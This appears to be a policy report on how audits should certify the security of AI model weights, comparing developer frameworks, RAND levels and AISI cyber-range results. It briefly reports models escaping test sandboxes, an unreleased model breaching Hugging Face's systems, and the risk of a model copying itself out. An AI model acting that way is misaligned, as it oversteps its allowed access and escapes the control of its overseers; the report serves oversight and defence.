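Two of the research projects come closer to the higher RAND levels. In the May 2026 edition of the roadmap, Anthropic said that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments, mainly to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, but had done little work on physical security to match. It planned to soon deploy some systems that run models in isolated environments. Anthropic does not present the prototypes as evidence that an attacker would fail.

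The other project checks that a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's prototype runs on production systems. For this work, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. The check verifies the integrity of the weights, meaning that nobody has swapped or altered them. It would still pass if a thief copied the file and ran it elsewhere.

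### Who checks Anthropic's claims

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review focuses on procedural compliance, not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company published its reports on time but would not have to check whether anyone could steal the weights.

The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes its security measures and discusses their effectiveness. An outside reviewer must examine the report only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly reach that threshold as soon as early 2027. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at any time.

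These reviewers receive an almost unredacted report, may ask follow-up questions and publish their comments. They are more independent than an assessor hired by a CMMC contractor, because the trust must approve them and they cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. But under the policy they judge the report's information and reasoning and need not test the system, whereas a Common Criteria evaluator tests the product itself even at EAL1. Anthropic chooses reviewers for their expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, so they may be poor judges of a data centre's network, although the company can send different sections to different specialists.

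Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. By 15 December 2026 it plans to publish a policy proposal on how governments can support such access, including who pays the evaluators and what protects their independence. Like a higher EAL, embedding would let evaluators see more and so give better evidence about whatever they examined. Its value for weight security would depend on whether their task included the systems that hold the weights.

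### Google DeepMind: RAND's goals without RAND's lists

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without extra protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and recommends a security level for each.

| Capability | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Helps attackers with few or moderate resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
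| Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Manipulates people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe harm (exploratory) | 2+ |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The capability determines how much protection the weights should have, much as sensitive information determines the protection required in CMMC. The security level then follows RAND's scale of attackers. According to a footnote, Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmarks. An assessor therefore could not pass or fail the company by checking whether it had implemented RAND's measures, and would have to judge whether the system can likely thwart the relevant attackers. The framework does not specify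 what evidence would settle that.

Google DeepMind added Level 2+. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this raised the security standard for misuse risks. The level builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, round-the-clock incident response and tests that imitate advanced persistent threats.

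RAND's OC3 consists of insiders and well-resourced criminals, so Levels 2+ and 3 address largely the same attackers. The levels differ mostly in their mechanisms. Level 3 may add measures that stop any one person from reaching the weights alone, harden the infrastructure and prevent data from leaving. The plus sign in "Level 2+", like the one in "EAL4+", does not show how far the additions raise the class of attacker the system can resist.

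Each recommendation reflects the drawbacks of stronger security as well as the threat. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, yet it recommends only Level 2+. It expects that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. The recommended level is therefore not a forecast of who will try to steal the weights.

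The company may also stay below the recommended level and accept the risk if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, or because the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. If two developers each protect a model at Level 2 when the framework recommends Level 4, each could cite the other to call its own security adequate. The comparison is reasonable because protecting one model achieves little if a rival leaves an equivalent one exposed. But an auditor would then be certifying that the company's security matches its competitors', and would need to know how well they protect their weights.

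Google DeepMind's framework applies the levels to unauthorised changes to the weights and to a model copying itself out, as well as to theft. Google DeepMind uses the levels for misalignment and AI-research risks as the most useful reference available, while noting that RAND did not design its framework for those risks.

Google tests its infrastructure with penetration tests and "other kinds of assessments", and its internal governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework does not assign an outside assessor to confirm a security level.

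### OpenAI: the model's danger and a list of protections

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for models, High and Critical. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High, and also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. An internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

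When safeguards begin matters for weights, because a thief can steal a model that the company has never released. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's second version, reports that reaching High also triggers security controls, and that only the safeguards against misuse depend on external deployment. It adds that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model that reaches Critical.

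The gap mattered in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical for cyber capabilities. OpenAI listed its safeguards during development, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". These are mechanisms, and outsiders cannot tell how much was "enhanced" because they do not know the starting point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework that month, after another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

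OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the protections for weights in more detail:

- Unreleased weights: encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs.
- Interfaces to the weights: authorised staff only, with limits on the rate of access.
- Insiders: screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity, and models that run in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections.
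- Assurance: internal and external assessments, including attacks by testers, ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside auditor reports whether an organisation's controls worked over a period of time. Neither the standard nor the audit ranks attackers. OpenAI's programme aims to protect model weights, but a reader would need to know the scope of each audit to tell whether the auditors examined the machines that store the weights.

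OpenAI names no RAND level or class of attacker in its list of controls. Requiring approval from several people should stop an engineer who acts alone, but two engineers working together might get through. A sandbox on the list may also fail, since Axios refers to incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers escaped sandboxes during testing. An escape is not the same as a theft of weights, but it shows why an assessor should test a mechanism instead of recording that it exists.

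### The laws behind OpenAI's framework

OpenAI wrote the governance framework to meet the baseline requirements of several AI laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It is also a public summary of how the company complies with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says the summary covers how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks and ensures "adequate cybersecurity protection" for models covered by the EU's AI Act.

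Adequate protection depends on the attacker, which the framework's public security section does not specify. It is more exact about harm, and the risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold helps determine which models need protection, much as an impact category does for a federal system, but not how strong the protection must be.

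OpenAI will assess the governance framework at least once every 12 months. It will consider whether the framework is still adequate and, for the EU Code, plan remedies for any failure to follow it. OpenAI does this assessment itself, although outside auditors supply some of the evidence about security controls.

A developer's voluntary commitments can also differ from its legal ones. OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current law, and Anthropic uses separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who has checked a developer's legal document may therefore not have checked the security standard the developer advertises.

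### The same thief under three commitments

The table compares Anthropic's ASL-3 standard as defined in 2025, Google DeepMind's Level 2+ and OpenAI's governance framework by how they apply to particular attackers, which makes the differences easiest to see.

| Attacker | Anthropic, ASL-3 | Google DeepMind, Level 2+ | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-resourced criminal gang | In scope | Extra measures address it | General controls; no attacker named |
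| An engineer who can request access to the weights | Out of scope | Extra measures address insiders | Screening, monitoring and approval by several people |
| A state that targets the company with new attack methods | Out of scope | No stated goal of stopping it, though testers may imitate such groups | General controls; no attacker named |

An assessor could correctly pass all three companies against their own texts, but each pass would mean something different about the engineer. Anthropic's would not concern the engineer at all. Google DeepMind's would rest on a judgement that the extra measures were enough, and OpenAI's on the listed controls being in place.

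None of these documents reports an outside assessment against a RAND level.

| Text | Property named | Who checks | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard (2025) | Attackers resisted, with exclusions | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; Anthropic expected independent audits and tests | Anthropic's own 2025 report |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Strength of the argument for safety; roughly SL4 as an industry recommendation | Yearly outside review of procedure; outside review of Risk Reports in some cases | The company's own Risk Reports; no SL result in the policy |
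| Anthropic's roadmap, October 2026 | Completion of planned security improvements | Anthropic | Its own progress updates |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | RAND's security goals, chosen by model capability | Google's testers and governance bodies | None in the framework |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Danger of the model's capabilities | Internal advisory group, company leaders and a board committee | No security level |
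| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Protective mechanisms and how the company manages them | OpenAI and outside auditors | Cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, without findings on weights |

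## Which property a weight-security audit should certify

A regulator who wants an independent check on how AI developers guard their weights has to choose what the certificate should grade. The developers' own incentives are a poor guide because, as Nevo points out, a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its AI systems, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. An auditor could grade the attackers a system resists, the depth of the evidence, the mechanisms in place or the sensitivity of the model, or report several of these separately.

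### The attackers a system resists

The case for certifying attacker class has three premises:

1. The event a regulator wants to prevent is theft of the weights.
2. Whether a theft succeeds depends on what the thief can do compared with what the system can stop.
3. Of the four properties, only attacker class expresses that comparison.

RAND comes close to holding all three. It wrote its levels so that companies and policymakers could share an understanding of how security measures "translate into actual security". It warned that without a common reference, organisations can reach wildly different ideas of what it takes to stop the same attacker. Google DeepMind adopted the same goals for its framework. But RAND does not offer its levels as a compliance regime, so the step from a useful scale to a certificate is the author's own.

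The main difficulty with such a rating is testing it. A small firm can imitate an amateur or a lone professional quite well, but no firm can imitate a top-priority operation by a major state. The rating is therefore hardest to test at the levels where a mistake would matter most.

### How much a failed break-in proves

Suppose testers try *n* times to steal the weights and fail every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

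(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true success rate were higher than this bound, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

To "likely thwart" an operation, a system must at least make it fail more often than it succeeds. Supporting even this weakest reading takes five failures. Five failures are still compatible with a success rate of 45%, and at that rate three operations would include at least one success 83% of the time. An auditor who took "likely" to mean 95% would need 59 failures.

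Five full imitations of RAND's reference operation would cost up to $5 million for OC3, $50 million for OC4 and $5 billion for OC5, based on the maximum budget for each level. An OC4 operation also lasts a year.

Real tests are weaker evidence than the table implies, mainly because the attempts are not independent. Testers from one firm share tools and training, so if the first team doesn't know a technique, the next four probably don't either. In the extreme case, five attempts by the same firm are only as informative as one, and the bound is 95% instead of 45%. If two firms made the five attempts and each used its own methods, the bound might be nearer 78%.

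Repairs also complicate the count. If the third team gets in and the developer closes the gap, the fourth and fifth teams are testing a different system. A developer could keep repairing and retesting until five teams in a row failed, then report only those five attempts. One success in five attempts puts the bound at about 66%, so an auditor needs to know the total number of attempts.

The hired team may also be much weaker than the attacker it imitates. Nevo wants government testers to use state techniques that commercial penetration testing "cannot replicate". Some of the attack vectors on RAND's list, such as extortion and military takeover, would be illegal for a firm to use against a client's staff or buildings. States also reuse their tools, so RAND expects one more operation to cost them far less than developing the attack from scratch. A $10 million test is therefore a weaker attack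 than a $10 million operation by an agency that already owns the tools.

These problems are worse at the higher levels. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about digital attacks than about spies, physical intrusion and side channels. An auditor can reasonably combine tests and judgement to certify that a system resists OC2, and perhaps OC3. Above that, the certificate could report the tests and label the rating as a judgement. The objection therefore rules out presenting SL5 as a test result, but it doesn't rule out certifying the lower levels.

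### Repeated tests with AI models

AI models can make repeated attempts that nobody could afford with human teams. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its defences, which included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects each machine. Models started with a network connection but no login, and had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research part of the network.

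AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/12), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%.

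GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 59 runs would cost about $10,000, although failed runs may cost more because they continue until the budget runs out. RAND's SL4 benchmark already calls for both automated and manual attempts to take the weights, and models like this one make the automated attempts a much more demanding test.

But 59 failures by one model put an upper bound on only that model's success rate. An auditor who tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, would have seen every run fail and could have calculated a reassuring bound that was correct for Sol. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeds on the same network close to 100% of the time.

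Test results depend on the token budget as well as the model. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical cyber evaluations allow. A test that stops early can record a failure where an attacker using more tokens would have succeeded. A certificate that relies on such tests should therefore list the model, the number of runs and the token limit.

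Zero Energy does not show that a well-run AI developer would lose its weights to these models. The simulation ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, no security team watching the network, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials turned off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services from the start, a position AISI described as "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur). RAND's benchmarks include basic incident response from SL1 and effective traps for intruders at SL3, so an SL3 developer should have defences that the simulation lacked.

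Peter Haigh is deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

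### How quickly a rating goes out of date

RAND's experts estimated what was feasible for each class of attacker in 2024, and those estimates can become outdated as attackers improve. A technique can become easier. If AI tools raise OC2's score for a technique from 1 to 2, the countermeasure moves from the SL3 benchmark to SL2 under RAND's rule, and a developer who built only to the old SL2 list doesn't have it. Attackers can also find a technique that isn't on the list, and rescoring the listed techniques would not help with that.

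The first has more evidence behind it. The NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would enable more state and non-state attackers to break into systems. *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, in The Straits Times, reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected a surge in incidents because attackers can now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne said this in November 2026, a month before AISI announced its results. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models devised new techniques for the problems they met. Both accounts may be right, because finding a new way past one hardened service is a smaller step than inventing a new kind of attack.

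AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two models then exceeded both trends. The table applies the two doubling times to certificates of different durations.

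| Certificate valid for | Growth in task length, doubling every 8 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 3 years | 23 times | about 200 times |

The bottom row is a calculation, not a forecast. AISI warns that its fitted curve does not predict the future, and the longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours. Task length also does not convert directly into the staff and money that define RAND's categories. Even so, CMMC's three-year interval between assessments looks far too long for a claim about attackers.

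Weaker attackers gain the most when a capability reaches open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with the safeguards removed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two such models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects the capability seen in Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

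Five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, at $168 each, would fit within the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's amateur category. An amateur would still have to gain the access to a real network that the models had at the start of the test, and avoid detection by the people monitoring it. But budget, which RAND's definitions partly rely on to separate amateurs from professionals, would no longer do so.

The gap between closed and open models suggests a rule for expiry dates, which is this report's own proposal. Suppose an auditor uses the best closed model available, with its safeguards off, to attack a system, and the attack fails. If the gap holds, a comparable model that anyone can download is at least four months away. The auditor could therefore let the claim about AI-assisted attackers stand for four months, then repeat the test. AISI did not know whether open models would reproduce the latest jumps, so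 the gap could widen or shrink further.

A fixed expiry date is not enough, because experts can misjudge how fast AI is advancing. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The article also reports that the NCSC advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A certificate should therefore also lapse early if a new model does much better on tests like AISI's, if the developer changes where it keeps the weights, or if someone breaks in.

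Full exercises with human teams are too slow to repeat every four months, since even an OC3 operation can last that long. An auditor could repeat the AI tests every four months and the human exercises every year, and set separate expiry dates for the claims that depend on each.

### The depth of the evidence

An auditor can be much more confident about what it did than about whether a theft will happen. One view is that an audit should therefore certify only what the auditor knows first-hand, which is the documents it read, the code it examined and the attacks it tried. The Common Criteria take roughly this position for products, since an EAL mostly grades how thoroughly a product was examined. Anthropic's move towards judging developers' arguments about security also emphasises evidence, but lets the developer choose it.

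Zero Energy illustrates why depth is worth grading. Diario TI reports that the NCSC reviewed the network's design and found no complete route to the target, and that AISI's own review missed the misconfigured router. The reviewers were competent, and the network was small and commissioned by AISI itself. The models then got through it in every completed run. A certificate based on a determined attack would have justified a very different degree of confidence from one based on design review.

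An auditor can examine a weak claim very thoroughly. A developer might claim only that it encrypts the weight file on disk. Evaluators could check the encryption for a year, read every line of the code and award the highest grade. A thief could still copy the weights from the memory of a machine that had decrypted them to run the model. Windows 2000 had the same problem on a larger scale, because evaluators examined it against a profile that assumed a friendly network.

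Defenders of evidence grades can argue that a regulator should set one claim in advance for every developer's auditor to examine. This works, but the certificate's meaning then depends on that claim as well as the depth of the audit, and the regulator still has to decide what the claim should be. If the claim is that criminals can't steal the weights, the certificate is partly about resistance to a class of attacker.

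Examining code deeply also takes a lot of work. Nevo notes that leading AI companies may have codebases of up to billions of lines, which nobody can examine closely in full. For SL3, RAND recommends that code with access to the weights offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible, which makes a deep examination more practical. Evaluators could read all the code for such an interface and treat the rest of the company's software as hostile.

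### The protective mechanisms

People who certify mechanisms start from the premise that a result should not depend on the assessor. Two assessors who check for hardware security keys, or for a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, will usually agree on whether they are there. Developers also know in advance what they have to build. FIPS 140-3 and CMMC take this approach, as does the SL5 Task Force's draft for AI data centres. RAND shares some of this reasoning and warns that organisations can follow an overly flexible framework and still be insecure.

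However, a developer can have every mechanism on a list and still lose the weights. An assessor could accurately have ticked off every one of Zero Energy's defences, and the two Astra models would still have succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs. RAND also warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention from an organisation's specific needs to a fixed set of requirements. RAND's experts agreed more on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which mattered most. A list can therefore contain several measures that add little, and an assessor who counts ticks would treat them as equal to the essential ones.

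A list of mechanisms gives an assessor a reliable way to fail a system. If any employee can copy the weights with one password, the assessor can refuse a certificate without a theory about attackers. The absence of a basic mechanism is strong evidence of weakness, but its presence is only modest evidence of strength. The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy was also a list, including passkeys, tested backups, and fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new but argued that the urgency of carrying it out was new. An audit should therefore treat mechanisms as a minimum requirement and base the grade on something else.

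### The sensitivity of the model

A regulator cares more about the theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon than about the theft of one that drafts marketing copy. Stronger protection costs money and slows research, so it makes sense to require more of it where a theft would do more harm. CMMC works this way for defence information, and Google DeepMind uses a model's capabilities to recommend a security level. Neither treats a model's or file's sensitivity as a measure of how well it is protected. One argument for having the certificate grade sensitivity is that regulators have little time and should be able to see at once which companies hold the most dangerous models.

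If a certificate's grade rose with the danger a model posed, a company with careless security could get a higher grade just by training a more capable model. Customers would very likely take that grade as a sign of better security.

Sensitivity still matters for deciding how much protection the weights need. RAND says that its levels do not by themselves imply what security outcomes a company needs, and an auditor who finds that a system resists criminals still does not know whether that is enough. The regulator should decide that separately, much as a plant's owner under IEC 62443 sets a target level before anyone measures the achieved level.

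That decision needs updating too. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. The weights had become more worth stealing even though no new model had launched. Sensitivity can also fall, for instance once an open-weight model matches the closed one.

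### Several properties, stated separately

Each of the four properties leaves out something a regulator needs, and combining them into one total would not be meaningful. This suggests that a certificate should report them side by side. This argument is the author's own, but it has precedents in ITSEC's separate ratings and in the separate levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use for weights and algorithmic insights.

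The certificate would state which attackers the system can resist, along with the scope, evidence, exclusions and date of the audit. It would list security mechanisms only as a minimum set that the assessor has checked. It would not state how sensitive the weights are, because the regulator decides that.

Consider an imagined developer, Pellworm AI, whose best model is called P4. Pellworm trains and studies P4 on its own site and serves customers from there. A hosting partner also holds a copy and runs it for a few large clients. An auditor examines Pellworm's own site and judges that it can likely thwart OC3 attackers. The first specimen certificate reads:

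> Certificate of weight security. Pellworm AI: SL3.

The second describes the same audit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attackers resisted | In the assessors' judgement, a theft would more likely fail than succeed if attempted by an outside group of ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or by one employee acting alone |
| Scope | The weights of P4 on Pellworm's own site, during training, research, internal use and public service |
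| Evidence | Assessors confirmed a minimum list of mechanisms and read all the code of the interface to the weights. Two firms made five attempts at theft, each lasting six weeks: three from outside, two with an employee's login. An AI model with its safeguards off made 59 attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. No attempt reached the weights, and there were no others |
| Exclusions | The hosting partner's copy; two or more employees acting together; operations in OC4 and OC5; tampering with the weights; algorithmic insights |
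| Dates | Tests ended on 27 November 2026. The judgement about attackers lapses on 27 March 2027, or earlier if the weights move, someone breaks in, or a new AI model does much better on public cyber tests |

The scope field uses four of the five environments in which RAND considered protecting models. It omits deployment by a separate organisation, where the excluded copy is held. The assessors could honestly sign both certificates, but a regulator could draw quite different conclusions from them.

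| Regulator's question | From "SL3" alone | From the second certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Could a criminal gang take P4? | Probably not, if the assessor used RAND's definition and not just its list of measures | Probably not from Pellworm's site; nobody has checked the partner's |
| Could an employee? | Probably not, since OC3 includes insiders | Probably not alone; two together might |
| How strong is the evidence? | Unknown | Five human attempts, all shorter than the several months a gang might take, plus 59 by one AI model |
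| Is the rating still good in 2028? | Unknown | No, it lapsed in March 2027 |
| Is this enough protection for P4? | Depends on what P4 can do | Depends on what P4 can do |

The second certificate also lets the regulator check the assessors' reasoning. Only three of the five human attempts imitated outsiders, so they put the upper bound on an outsider's success at 63%. The two attempts with an employee's login give a bound of 78%. The 59 AI runs give 5%, but only for that model under that token limit. None of these figures alone supports "more likely fail than succeed" for the attackers named, so the judgement must also rest on the review of the code and the mechanisms. The regulator can accept that or ask for more tests, which it would not know to do with the first certificate.

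The regulator's most urgent step would probably be to have the hosting partner assessed, since a thief who wants P4 would attack the less guarded copy. Relying on "SL3", the regulator might have approved Pellworm's plans while the easiest way to steal the weights was through a company that no auditor had visited.

Publishing the full certificate would show thieves where nobody has looked, because it lists the exclusions. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they can't responsibly share outside the company, and under its SL4 benchmark, developers treat some details of their weight security as sensitive. The regulator could receive the full certificate and the public a shorter one that omits the partner's name and the test details. The short version would still need to disclose that the assessment did not cover every copy, because customers would otherwise assume that it did.

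The more serious objection is that readers will reduce the second certificate to one number anyway, as they can already do with CMMC statuses and FIPS 140-3 ratings. Contracts need a simple threshold, and procurement officers are busy. If every contract reduces Pellworm's five fields to "SL3", the longer certificate will have cost more without changing anything.

Some of this will happen, but it does less damage than the objection implies. If someone shortens the second certificate, other readers can still look up the full version, but they cannot recover from the first certificate what its author left out. A regulator can also write rules about specific fields, such as refusing approval unless the scope covers every copy of the weights. A developer could not meet that rule by quoting a level.

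To make misleading summaries harder to produce, the certificate should carry no overall level. If contracts need a short form, it should include the scope and expiry date, as in "SL3, own site only, to March 2027". A developer that leaves a partner's copy of the weights out of the assessment would then have to disclose the omission, which gives it a reason to include the partner next time.

Newspapers will still print "SL3", and Pellworm's sales staff will use it too unless someone stops them. A regulator could make the sales staff's use of it a breach of the certificate's terms, much as the Common Criteria restrict claims about partial evaluations.
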